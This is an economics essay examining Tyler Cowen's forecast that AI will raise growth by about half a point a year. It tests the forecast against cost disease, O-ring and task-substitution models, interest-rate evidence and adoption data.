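# Tyler Cowen's argument that bottlenecks will hold AI's boost to growth to about half a point a year

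## What Cowen predicts and where the half point comes from

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who writes for the blog Marginal Revolution, expects artificial intelligence to become extremely capable and, over a generation, to remake how people live. But he expects it to raise economic growth by only about half a percentage point a year, because people, institutions, regulation, energy and other scarce inputs will limit what anyone can do with the extra intelligence. Several prominent figures at AI companies forecast growth of 10% a year or far more (Moll and Imas, *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, 2026). Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a disagreement between AI insiders and economists that has lasted for years, even when both sides had incentives to resolve it. Cowen is unusual in sharing the insiders' view of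 how capable AI will become but the economists' view of how it will affect growth.

The level of output is how much an economy produces in a year, usually measured as gross domestic product (GDP). The growth rate is how fast that level rises. A one-off improvement raises the level but doesn't change the growth rate afterward, while the gains from a lasting rise in the growth rate compound. If growth goes from 2% to 2.5% a year, it rises by half a percentage point, which is a quarter of the original rate.

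People often confuse two meanings of "takeoff". In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) gives the classic meaning as the time AI capability takes to advance from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, to superintelligence. She prefers to measure takeoff by AI's effect on the outside world, such as on the pace of progress in physical technology. The economic takeoff that Cowen doubts, in which output itself accelerates, is of this second kind. Its extreme form is explosive growth, usually taken to mean 20% to 30% a year or more, about ten times the modern norm.

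The last term is the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which buyers shift the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If a taxi firm with ten drivers and ten cars were given ninety more cars, it could hardly carry more passengers, because σ between cars and drivers is close to zero and the drivers are the bottleneck. If the cars could drive themselves, σ would jump and the business could grow tenfold. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the one that stays scarce takes a growing share of spending as the other gets cheaper. Much of the argument over Cowen's forecast is about whether AI is more like the extra cars that still need drivers or the self-driving ones.

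### The forecast from 2024 to 2026

Cowen gave the half-point estimate in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, recorded at a conference in 2024 and released in January 2025. Patel began by asking why AI would not bring growth of 20% or more. Cowen answered that AI systems would be smart and conscientious and would add "something like half a percentage point a year" to growth. He gave the example of a drug that would once have taken 20 years to develop and will now take ten, but will still have to go through the same clinical trials and regulatory review. He thought the difference would be enormous over 30 or 40 years but barely noticeable in any single year.

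Cowen's fullest statement of the argument followed on 3 February 2025 in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025), which makes nine numbered points. He starts with cost disease, the tendency of slow-improving sectors to take up a growing share of the economy, then moves to human bottlenecks and the O-ring model, in which the worst performer sets the level for everyone. He dismisses the standard growth models because he sees AI as less like extra labour or capital than like "some Star Trek technology" that fell into the backyard, and nobody knows how long people will take to fit it in with everything else they do. He adds that new technologies usually spread more slowly than sophisticated observers expect, and that electricity arguably took up to forty years. He also argues that growth has stayed close to 2% for centuries and that market prices show no sign of a rapid transformation.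 He ends by insisting that none of this rests on pessimism about AI models.

Cowen gives the half-point estimate in item seven and calls it "very much a guess". He does not derive it from an equation, which is consistent with his statement just before it that the usual models will not give reliable answers.

Cowen is sincerely optimistic about the technology. He told Patel that most economists are "asleep" to the promise of strong AI, and that he trusts AI researchers on what the systems will do and scholars of diffusion, who study how inventions spread, on how fast society will adopt them. This rule of trusting the experts in each field assumes that the two subjects separate cleanly. Diffusion scholars learned their lessons from technologies that people had to install, learn and reorganise around. Whether an AI agent can do much of that work itself is partly a question about AI, so under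 his own rule Cowen would also need to consult AI researchers on it.

In 2026 Cowen repeated the figure with little change. In a talk titled "AGI economy" at a summit that the software company Sana held in New York in May, he forecast that growth would rise from 2% to 2.5%. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* that he contrasted this with the 20% or 40% that some in Silicon Valley claim. He gave the same numbers on Sana's podcast, Strange Loop, in the episode *AI will change everything, just not all at once*. He also said there that he would change his mind if he saw highly inefficient institutions rushing to build AI into their work. He sees "no logical barrier" to that but thinks it very unlikely.

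Cowen's tone shifted slightly in a July 2026 conversation with the economist Daron Acemoglu, Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*. He recalled the half-point productivity gain of the late 1990s and said he would be "shocked" if AI did not do at least as much. That makes half a point sound more like a minimum than a central guess, though he also rejected the "crazy utopian or dystopian estimates". He does not appear to have revised the figure since. In an August column, he answered "Not much" to a friend who had asked what could stop or significantly slow AI's advance.

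Cowen's forecast has stayed the same while the models, and his opinion of them, have changed a lot. This is consistent with his argument, because if capability is not what limits growth, better models should not change the estimate. It also means that only evidence about institutions or growth itself, not news about capability, can count against his forecast.

### What half a point amounts to

| Growth per year | Years for output to double | Output after 30 years (today = 100) |
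|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 181 |
| 2.5% | 28 | 210 |
| 5% | 14 | 432 |
| 20% | 4 | about 23,700 |

After 30 years, an economy growing at 2.5% produces about 16% more than one growing at 2%. It reaches the slower economy's year-30 output in year 24. After 40 years the gap is about 22%. These are large gains, but Cowen writes that with compounding the world becomes "very different a few decades out", and an extra half point of growth does not compound into that much difference. Most of the change in the table's second row would have happened anyway, since an economy growing at 2% is 81% larger after 30 years.

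His better defence is that growth statistics record new goods badly. On the podcast with Sana he imagined a cure for pancreatic cancer. Statisticians estimate real growth by comparing the prices of the same goods at two dates, and the cure has no earlier price. In effect its price fell "from infinity to some finite sum", and no obvious rate of change describes that. In principle statisticians could use the lowest price at which nobody would have bought the cure, but no market records it. He also said that a worker who finishes a four-hour memo in ten minutes and takes the rest of the time as leisure is better off, though GDP does not change. He expects many of AI's best uses to be in health care, which he thinks could grow to 30% or 40% of GDP. He considers it the most bottlenecked sector.

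This largely explains how AI could transform life while adding little to measured growth, but it raises two problems. The first is that statisticians also missed much of the value of antibiotics and electric light, so the historical 2% is too low for the same reason. AI stands out only if a larger share of its benefits escapes the statistics. That might well be true of a cure for most fatal diseases, but probably not of faster memo writing. The second problem concerns Cowen's fiscal argument. Lichtenberg reports that Cowen said at the May summit that growth of 2.5% would bring the $39 trillion US national debt to a manageable level. But governments tax measured income, so unmeasured gains in health and leisure don't reduce the debt, and longer lives increase pension spending.

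### The late 1990s

Cowen bases the half-point figure on one historical case. He told Joel Hellermark, the founder of Sana, that basic software and better inventory management raised US productivity growth by about half a point between 1995 and 1998. Cowen grants that AI is far better than that software, but he says "the quality of AI is not the bottleneck". He sees human adoption as the bottleneck, so he expects roughly the same gain again.

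Cowen's inference depends on both the half-point figure from the 1990s and the bottleneck argument, which is his reason for not scaling that figure up for a stronger technology. Slow human adoption may well hold AI back, but there is no particular reason it should limit AI to the same half point as inventory software, especially when Cowen expects AI to spread faster than electricity did.

Diane Coyle, in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), credits the spread of broadband internet with about one percentage point of extra US growth in the late 1990s, twice Cowen's figure. Part of the difference may be that they measure different things, since GDP growth depends on hours worked as well as on productivity. But if the choice of series can double the estimate, the late 1990s are a weak basis for Cowen's forecast.

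The episode was also short. *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026) describes it as a boom that temporarily interrupted a stagnation dating from the 1970s. Acemoglu made a similar point to Cowen directly. He said that firms had spent the previous 20 years making the investments that paid off after 1995, and that productivity growth from about 1980 to 2008 was not especially fast. He expects AI to follow the same pattern, with a year or two of rapid growth inside an ordinary decade. This objection seriously weakens Cowen's long-run claim, because the boost must last 30 or 40 years to make the "enormous difference" he describes, and a three-year episode cannot show that it will. If AI added half a point a year for ten years and then faded, output would end up about 5% above its old path.

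### The long run of 2%

The steadiness of growth gives Cowen's prediction broader support. He observes that North America has changed enormously since 1600, yet few years have seen growth very far from 2%. He doesn't claim he can explain this, and he advises anyone else who can't explain it to avoid great confidence in a forecast far from 2%.

Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来* ("AI and Our Economic Future"), gives a narrower, more careful version of the fact. US GDP per person has grown by an average of about 2% a year, with unusual steadiness, for 150 years, which is well under half of Cowen's period. Cowen himself told Sana that, as far as the poor statistics show, US growth in the late 19th and early 20th centuries was often below 1%. That fits poorly with the regularity he describes in his post.

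The steady 2% growth of the past 150 years doesn't imply that AI will add half a point. Electricity, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that period, and average growth stayed at about 2%. Perhaps each major technology only sustains growth as the effect of the last one fades. In that case AI would add about zero to the trend, and Cowen's estimate would be too high. The record gives some reason to doubt forecasts of 20% growth, but it doesn't show whether growth with AI will be 2% or 2.5%.

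Economic growth has departed from its long-run trend before. *The Economist*, as quoted by the blog Outside the Beltway, put world output growth at 0.1% a year over the 17 centuries before 1700. Patel made the same objection using the example of a farmer in 2000 BC, who could have talked sensibly about bottlenecks and still been wrong about the Industrial Revolution. Cowen replied that he and the farmer would have agreed that it would take a long time. Later in the interview, he added that typical growth during the Industrial Revolution was only about 1.5% a year.

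Both men can cite that history, because its implications depend on whether one multiplies or adds. Growth rose from 0.1% to 1.5%, a fifteenfold increase, and fifteen times today's 2% is 30%. The same rise was 1.4 percentage points, which would bring today's rate to 3.4%. We can't tell from a single acceleration which calculation is right, but it does show that a long record of stable growth doesn't guarantee more of the same. Even the smaller increase, 1.4 points, is nearly three times Cowen's half point.

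Patel also raised the example of China, which grew at about 10% a year for decades after Deng Xiaoping took power. Cowen answered that China started from an income of something like $200 a head. Poor countries can copy what rich ones have already worked out, so we can learn little from China about how fast an economy at the technological frontier can grow. China's growth does show that a large society, including its bureaucracy, can live through change at that speed.

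### What market prices can show

"Startlingly normal" was Cowen's description of real interest rates and stock prices when he spoke to Patel. His post adds that traders do know about AI and AGI. The reasoning behind the interest-rate half of this comes from Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have less reason still. Either belief, if it were common, would push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In the simplest textbook model,

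r = ρ + γg

where r is the real rate, ρ is impatience (including the yearly risk of extinction), g is expected growth in consumption, and γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. With γ at 2, a common choice, expected growth of 20% instead of 2% would raise the real rate by 36 percentage points. Nobody could miss that. When they first made the argument, in an online post, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year horizons were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong.

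By the same formula, the test is a weak check on Cowen's own number. An extra half point of growth would raise the real rate by one point, and budget deficits or central banks can easily move it as much. A small chance of upheaval is also hard to detect. If investors saw a one-in-ten chance that abundance or extinction would make a 30-year bond worthless to its holder, its yield would need to rise by only about a third of a percentage point to compensate them. Calm bond prices are good evidence that investors do not consider explosive growth the most likely outcome, though they may still give it a small chance.

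Since Cowen wrote, Andrews and Farboodi have tracked US government bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025 (*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, July 2026 version). Oddly, long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls clustered around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus brought forward their dates for AGI. In the simple model, this means that good news for AI lowered expected growth or the perceived chance of an extreme outcome.

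An earlier version of the paper, from 2025, covered only releases in 2023 and 2024 and also found that yields fell. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered with a flat "No". Andrews and Farboodi now argue nearly the opposite, that investors seem to take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because model releases move the prices of assets not directly related to AI. They also argue that the data can't settle what investors expect to happen to growth.

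Yields could fall while growth expectations rise for several reasons. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, the safe interest rate drops to near zero even as growth climbs from 2% to 11% (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). The gains may go mainly to people who own risky assets, leaving the households that price safe bonds expecting smaller gains. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest instead that AI improves the government's finances and so makes its debt safer. The pattern is also fragile. Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and that the combined effect of open and closed releases was hard to distinguish from zero.

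"Normal" has also become a less safe description. In 2026 the Reuters columnist Mike Dolan argued that the investment boom and hopes of a long productivity surge were already raising borrowing costs. Yet in March Halperin, who helped originate the interest-rate argument, was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not showing up in rates, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*. Cowen's appeal to prices is weaker than it was in early 2025 because informed people now disagree about whether rates reflect expectations of faster growth at all.

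He has also applied the argument to people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, challenging them to make forecasts that someone could invest in. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that the worriers he knows have done so, and that their advice is mostly bullish: buy Nvidia, or buy options that pay out if the whole stock market soars. Worriers believe first that AI will be transformative and only then that it may kill everyone, and the first belief matters more to an investor. The Nvidia tip paid off well, which suggests that prices had once undervalued AI. But Nvidia's shares are a claim on its profits, which could multiply even in an economy growing at 2.5%. The options on the whole market are closer to a bet against Cowen, and bets of that general kind can lose a lot of money. Cowen mentions that Situational Awareness, an AI-focused hedge fund,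 lost $35 billion in two weeks of July 2026.

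## Slow sectors and human bottlenecks

Cowen first points to slow-changing sectors to explain what would hold the economy back once machines can do most of the thinking. He listed them for Patel: government consumption at about 18% of GDP, health care at almost 20%, education at 6% or 7%, and nonprofits. He called the figures guesses and said they add up to half the economy. In his 2026 conversation with Sana, he put their share at "at least 40%", maybe 50%. He expects these institutions to adopt AI late and use it badly. They won't quickly go out of business for failing to improve, and he thinks replacing them would take about 30 years.

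### How cost disease works

Cowen also expects the slow sectors to take up a growing share of the economy, through the cost disease that William Baumol and William Bowen first described for string quartets. Coey (2025) explains it with an economy that produces only houses and code. To put numbers on his example, suppose there are 100 workers, each of whom can make one house or one unit of code a year, and people want the two in equal amounts. Fifty workers build houses and fifty write code, so the economy produces 50 of each a year.

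Now coders become ten times as productive. Nobody wants ten units of code per house, so most coders move into building. The economy ends up with 91 builders and 9 coders, and output of each good rises from 50 to 91. Builders are no more productive than before but earn the same wage as coders, so a house now costs ten times as much as a unit of code, and houses take 91% of all spending. A second tenfold improvement in coding raises output only from 91 to 99, and further improvements add almost nothing.

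The example assumes that people won't trade houses for code at all (σ = 0). Coey notes that the slow sector still ends up with nearly all the spending whenever σ is below 1. Total growth is the average of the sectors' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending, so a sector that becomes cheap enough contributes little to it. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, suggests that if agricultural productivity doubled again tomorrow, the GDP statistics would barely change. Diane Coyle's essay for the Bennett School of Public Policy gives the example of electricity, which now accounts for only about 2% of British GDP although the rest of the economy couldn't run without it.

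The US record broadly fits this argument. Nordhaus's *Baumol's Diseases* studied American industries from 1948 to 2001 and found that prices rose faster in technologically stagnant industries, and that those industries' growing share of the economy tended to lower overall productivity growth. This drag may be smaller in the future. CEPR's *Structural change and productivity slowdown* projects that it will be less than half the post-war figure over the next 60 years, because the slowest services don't take over the whole economy. But that simulation extends recent trends in each sector. If AI greatly speeds up productivity growth in some sectors but not others, the gap widens and cost disease gets worse.

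Cowen's argument also depends on whether the same sectors stay slow. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, agree with him that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". But in their model, automated goods' share of GDP shrinks as those goods get cheaper and grows as more tasks are automated. Cowen's argument requires the first effect to be stronger, and they say that economists don't know enough about how automation spreads to tell which will be.

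### How much of the economy is slow

Official figures come close to Cowen's guesses. Government consumption and investment made up 17.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product* (2026). CMS's *National Health Expenditures 2024 Highlights* puts health spending at 18.0% in 2024, up from 17.7% the year before. Nonprofits made up 5.2% in 2023, according to Independent Sector's *Health of the U.S. Nonprofit Sector* (2024). With Cowen's number for education, the total is about 47%.

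That total counts a lot of activity twice. Public schools belong to both government and education, and a nonprofit hospital belongs to both health care and the nonprofit sector. The spending figures also include what slow institutions buy from other companies, such as drugs, software and weapons, and some of those companies may adopt AI quickly. Value added is a narrower measure that covers only what an industry itself contributes. Private education, health care and social assistance make up 8.7% of GDP in the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Value Added by Industry* (2026). General government added $3.2 trillion in 2025, or about a tenth of GDP, according to the bureau's *Gross value added* (2026). Together, these sectors make up about a fifth of the economy rather than half.

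The narrower measure probably understates the problem, because a hospital that is slow to change also delays its suppliers' sales. Cowen also thinks most American companies outside technology "still haven't woken up", so he could reach half by adding slow private firms. But he couldn't attribute their slowness to a lack of competition, as he can with a government department.

### A two-sector example

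Suppose Cowen is right that half the economy is sluggish. As an illustration, not a forecast, let output grow by 2% a year in the slow half and 20% in the responsive half. Each half starts with 50% of spending, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5. Each time the responsive half's output doubles relative to the slow half's, its relative price falls by 75%, so the ratio of spending on it to spending on the slow half falls by 50%.

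| Year | Responsive half's share of spending | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11% |
| 5 | 31% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 16% | 5.0% |
| 20 | 4% | 2.7% |

Cost disease cuts growth from 11% to 2.7% even though neither half slows down. But growth still averages 5.4% over the 20 years, which leaves output 93% higher than a steady 2% would have. Adding half a point a year to that 2% would have left output only 10% higher.

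So Cowen's estimate also requires AI to add little to growth in the responsive half of the economy. For the whole economy to grow 2.5% a year, that half would have to grow only about 3%, which means AI would add just one percentage point in the sectors where little holds it back. Cowen seems to believe something like this. When Joel Hellermark of Sana asked him about the parts of the economy without bottlenecks, he said "there aren't many", named coding as the obvious one, and called it an open question how much better coding would help the rest of the economy. This claim is separate from his claim that half the economy is sluggish, and he gives much less evidence for it.

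The result depends on the assumptions. If σ were 0.2, so that a 10% change in relative prices shifted purchases by only about 2%, growth would average 2.9%, much closer to Cowen's figure. If only a fifth of the economy were slow, as the value-added figures suggest, growth would average 9.8%. If 2% and 20% were growth rates of productivity, with workers free to move into the slow half as Coey's coders do, it would average 7.4%. Moll and Imas also think that slow automation and shifting spending will restrain growth, but they consider 4% to 5% a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They stress how uncertain that is, but an economist can accept most of Cowen's reasoning and still expect AI to add several times as much growth as he does.

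### If AI can supply the workers

Patel objected that cost disease depends on a shortage of labour. A barber's wage rises because the barber could work somewhere more productive. Patel said that AI could give every barbershop 1,000 times the workers, and asked why cost disease would still occur.

Cowen answered that cost disease is one case of a more general problem. If production needs five inputs and one of them, intelligence, becomes plentiful, the other four limit output more tightly and extra intelligence is worth less. He gave Patel the example of clean water, which much of sub-Saharan Africa still lacks although the intelligence needed to provide it isn't scarce. He later told *The Economist* that as AI gets stronger, "the weaknesses of the other factors" hold people back more (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*, 2025).

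This answer is reasonable, but it makes the premise about slow sectors depend on the premise about bottlenecks. If AI can do a teacher's or a clerk's work, a shortage of teachers and clerks no longer explains why schools and government offices stay slow. Something else has to keep AI out or make it useless once adopted. Cowen therefore needs to show that the other inputs are hard to expand.

### Which bottlenecks can give way

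Cowen's best-known example is medicine. He writes that if AI produces ten times as many good drug ideas, the limit becomes how fast the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), approves them.

If drugs took ten years to develop instead of 20, the effect on growth would depend on whether inventions build on one another. If they don't, each one arrives ten years early and the flow then returns to its old rate. Applied to a whole economy growing at 2%, a ten-year head start makes output 22% higher, the same gain that an extra half point of growth a year produces over 40 years. But if each invention has to wait for the one before it, halving the wait doubles the pace of progress, and growth goes from 2% to 4%. Cowen doesn't derive his estimate this way. Real research is a mixture of the two cases, so the same speedup could add anywhere from half a point to two points to annual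 growth.

Even if Congress changed the rules for approving drugs, diseases would still take time to progress. A trial of whether a drug adds five years to people's lives may therefore take at least five years, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome. Other experiments also depend on physical processes. Cowen doubts that simulation will replace experiments in most sciences within 20 or 30 years, and he expects millions of people to find work running them. Training those people and building the laboratories would take time, but money can reduce shortages of both.

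New power stations also depend on both government permits and construction, and Cowen thinks new nuclear plants could take ten years or more. The shortage is already raising prices. Alvarez and colleagues, whose abstract appears on Marginal Revolution, found that growth in data centres raised electricity prices and employment in the surrounding US counties.

Legal liability is almost entirely a matter of policy. Somebody has to answer for a medical decision or a court filing, and Cowen expects that to remain a human job. Carl Benedikt Frey of Oxford, in Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), uses the term "verification tax" for the time an expert has to spend checking what AI drafts, which uses up part or all of the time saved by drafting it faster. He cites the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which filed a motion with AI-invented citations that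 opposing counsel caught. Better models should make fewer such mistakes, and other models can do some of the checking, so experts should need to spend less time on it. But a person will still be legally required to sign unless lawmakers change that rule.

Cowen also says it is "a very tough sell" to tell a 40-year-old worker to relearn an entire job. He expects a "massive fight" once AI visibly changes how people live, mostly with people who raised their children for a different kind of world and don't want this one. He told Patel he had no prediction of how that fight would go. This is a problem for a numerical forecast, because liability, licensing and much of drug approval and energy supply depend on politics. Half a point may be too high if voters block AI, and it could easily be too low if they decide they want the cures AI could bring.

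Bottlenecks that policy creates also do more harm as AI improves. A slow regulator delays far more useful treatments when there are hundreds of good drugs to approve instead of a few. This makes reform more valuable, but it also gives the people whom the old rules protect more reason to defend them.

### Getting round slow institutions

Many people who expect faster growth reply that AI could take over the meetings, paperwork and approvals that cause the delay, or that new firms could design their work around AI and leave those steps out. Patel, for example, said that AI would write the best report the FDA had ever seen. Cowen told Hellermark that firms could try to remove people altogether, and that this will happen in some sectors, but that most of the economy will still need people involved for another two or three decades. He expects AI to automate call centres much more fully within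 ten years, but they are a small part of most economies. Elsewhere, he argues, startups will have to displace incumbents, which "can take a generation".

A new company can compete with a law firm or a tutoring business, but not with a tax authority, and it can't open a hospital without a licence. Cowen's argument is strong in those last two cases. But people can also switch to something that does the same job in a different way. Coey points out that recordings turned out to be a pretty good substitute for Baumol's string quartet. If patients start using AI for advice they once got at a clinic, spending can move away from the slow sector without any hospital changing how it works.

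Even if AI took a generation, or 30 years, to double what schools and hospitals can do, it would add 2.3 percentage points a year to growth in those sectors. Slow adoption would hold the boost to Cowen's half point only if the eventual gain were also small.

Cowen set aside China's fast growth because the country had started so poor, but a hospital that uses almost none of what current AI can do is in a rather similar position. Better methods already exist, and it has to copy them. The further institutions fall behind the technology, the more room they have for catch-up growth, if they are allowed to pursue it.

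### How fast AI is spreading

Cowen bases his view that institutions will catch up slowly on the history of technology, especially the roughly 40 years that electricity took. Robin Hanson gives the usual explanation in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* (Overcoming Bias), which is that steam, electricity and personal computers paid off only after firms had reorganised their work and invested in whatever else the new machines required. He quotes Andrew McAfee's contrary view that generative AI will spread faster because it arrives over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Cowen also expects AI to move faster than electricity did, but he doesn't say how much faster. If AI took 20 years instead of 40, the same total gain would add about twice as much to growth each year over that shorter period.

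People have started using AI quickly. Hellermark estimated that more than half of knowledge workers were using it within two or three years. Surveys by Bick and colleagues, which Conversable Economist summarised in April 2026, found that a larger share of workers use generative AI in the United States than in Europe, and that American users spend more of their working time on it. Companies with better personnel management also tend to use it more. This supports Cowen's view that institutions set the pace, but it also suggests that the pace can change, because managers can learn.

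The gains are harder to measure. ITIF's *Will AI be the next growth engine* (2025) reports that AI users told the St. Louis Federal Reserve they saved about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week, or 5.5% of their time. As Cowen says, they probably take some of the saved time as leisure. Frey cites a field study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support staff by 14%, and a trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. The programmers used tools from early 2025, and coding has changed so much since then that the second result is a poor guide to the present. In a February 2026 note to clients, quoted in Fortune (2026), Stephen Brown of Capital Economics said that output in information and communication technology had risen in the third quarter while employment fell. He took this as a sign that AI was contributing a lot. That sector belongs to the responsive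 part of the economy, where gains must stay small for Cowen's estimate to hold.

OECD economists have tried to combine evidence of this kind by multiplying the gain on each task by the share of tasks that AI can help with and the share of firms likely to adopt it. As Conversable Economist reports, they estimate that AI will add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over the next decade if adoption is slow. If firms adopt AI as fast as people adopted mobile phones, and AI can also do more than it does now, the estimate rises to as much as 1.3 points. Cowen's half point is near the low end of that range. The higher estimate assumes better AI as well as faster adoption, but Cowen holds that the quality of AI is not the bottleneck.

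## The O-ring argument and its formal version

Cowen expects people to limit output even in firms that have already adopted AI. In his February 2025 post, he argues that when humans and AI work together, the worst performer determines the result. He says this will soon be the human, and that making the AI even smarter will then achieve little. For example, if a lawyer needs a week to read a contract, an AI that drafts it in a second instead of a minute saves less than a minute overall.

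The idea comes from the O-ring model, named after the rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger. In 1986, the failure of one cheap seal destroyed the shuttle, regardless of how good its other parts were.

### Kremer's model and the worst performer

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, describes production as a set of tasks, in any of which a worker may make a mistake. Leaving out capital, his formula is

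Y = A × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where Y is expected output, A is what the firm would produce if everyone worked perfectly, and each q is the quality of one task, from 0 to 1. A quality of 0.9 could mean that the worker ruins the product one time in ten. Numbers can't make up for quality here, since several careless workers are no substitute for one careful one.

Cowen's rule, that the worst performer alone sets the result, is stricter than Kremer's. In Kremer's formula above, raising the quality of any task by 10% raises output by 10%, even if that task was already the best. Under Cowen's rule, output is A × min(q₁, …, qₙ), so improving anyone but the worst performer changes nothing.

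Suppose a product takes ten equally important tasks, and AI perfects nine of them.

| Rule | Output before | Output after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst performer alone | 0.9 | 0.9 | none |
| Kremer's product, each quality 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.9 | 2.6 times |
| Weak links, σ = 0.3 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 times |

The last row measures how much of each task gets done instead of how well, and AI supplies nine of the tasks in unlimited amounts. Other tasks can then make up for a scarce one, but only a little.

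AI's improvement adds nothing to output only under the first rule. Under the other two, output more than doubles before the human task stops it from rising further. Spread over 30 years, that would add more than three percentage points a year to growth. The gain in Kremer's version depends on how well people do the tasks now. If each task already had a quality of 0.99, perfecting nine of them would raise output by only 9%.

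Better AI also makes it more profitable to improve the human task. Raising that task's quality from 0.9 to 0.99 adds about 0.035 to output when the other tasks are all at 0.9, and 0.09 when they are perfect. An employer who ignored the problem before would now gain 2.6 times as much by paying for training, checking or a machine that can do the job.

Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation* (2026), model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks whose qualities multiply. When machines take over some of the tasks, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb also find that a firm may have to automate several tasks together for any of the automation to be profitable, so steady progress in AI can lead to sudden jumps in automation.

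Workers can earn more in this model as long as machines do only part of the job. Chad Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them, yet there are more radiologists today and they earn more. Reading scans was only one of their tasks. Cowen reproduced Gans and Goldfarb's abstract in Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026). The abstract supports his view that people will remain valuable, but gives less support to the idea that human performance is a fixed ceiling.

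### What IQ and wages can show

Cowen cites the modestly higher earnings of people with higher IQs as evidence that extra intelligence is worth little. But this fits poorly with the O-ring model. Kremer found that wages and output rise steeply with skill when workers' quality levels multiply together, because firms match their most careful workers with one another. Ten people with a quality of 0.9 produce 0.35 of the maximum output, while ten with a quality of 0.95 produce 0.60, so making each person about 6% better raises the team's output by 72%.

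If most work followed the O-ring model, and IQ measured the relevant skill, small differences in IQ would bring large differences in pay. Perhaps reliability matters more than IQ. Or perhaps many jobs don't follow the model, in which case Cowen can't apply it to the whole economy.

Garett Jones takes the second view in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*. His model economy has O-ring jobs and "foolproof" jobs, in which two mediocre workers can do as much as one excellent worker. He wants to explain why differences in skill cause modest wage gaps within a country but accompany massive productivity gaps between countries. The gaps between countries may be the better guide to AI's effects, because AI would raise the ability available to all employers at once. They are still an uncertain guide, because rich countries can afford better schools and health care, so some of the link comes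 from wealth raising skill.

Neither comparison extends much beyond the human range. IQ studies compare people who differ fairly little compared with what AI might reach, and each of them can do only one person's work. An AI could be far more capable than any of them, or run as a million copies. Nobody could have predicted the effects of railways by comparing the wages of strong and weak porters. Cowen can still rely on his argument about other scarce inputs, but the wage data don't support it.

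### The gain from infinite automation

The most developed formal version of the argument comes from two Stanford economists. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy in which every task is essential:

Y = (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1

Here Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done and αᵢ is the task's importance. Either people or machines can do a task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Automation means switching a task from people to machines.

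They set σ at 0.3. Most of the estimates they cite of how easily firms substitute capital for labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and they treat these as upper limits on σ because firms in the data could also respond by automating more tasks. They also cite computers as evidence that σ is below 1. A chip has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of income in US private business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%.

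Now suppose AI supplies unlimited amounts of the tasks that currently account for a share s of all costs. In a competitive economy, a group of tasks' cost share equals its share of the sum inside the brackets. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so as the output of the automated tasks goes to infinity, their part of the sum goes to zero. What remains is 1−s of the original sum. Raising that to the power σ/(σ−1) gives

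new output ÷ old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table shows the percentage gain in output. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work at half of labour income, or a third of GDP.

| σ | Software (s = 2%) | Cognitive work (s = 1/3) | Half of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 238% | 700% |

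Jones now seems to prefer a lower σ. Conversable Economist reports that in his summer 2026 journal essay, replacing half of all inputs raises GDP by 19%, which is what the formula gives at σ = 0.2.

These are the best numbers anyone has offered for Cowen's argument, although he didn't produce them. At σ = 0.3, infinitely productive AI in all cognitive work raises output by 19%, which over 30 years adds about 0.6 percentage points to annual growth. Cowen's estimate of half a point therefore no longer seems strange for a very powerful technology.

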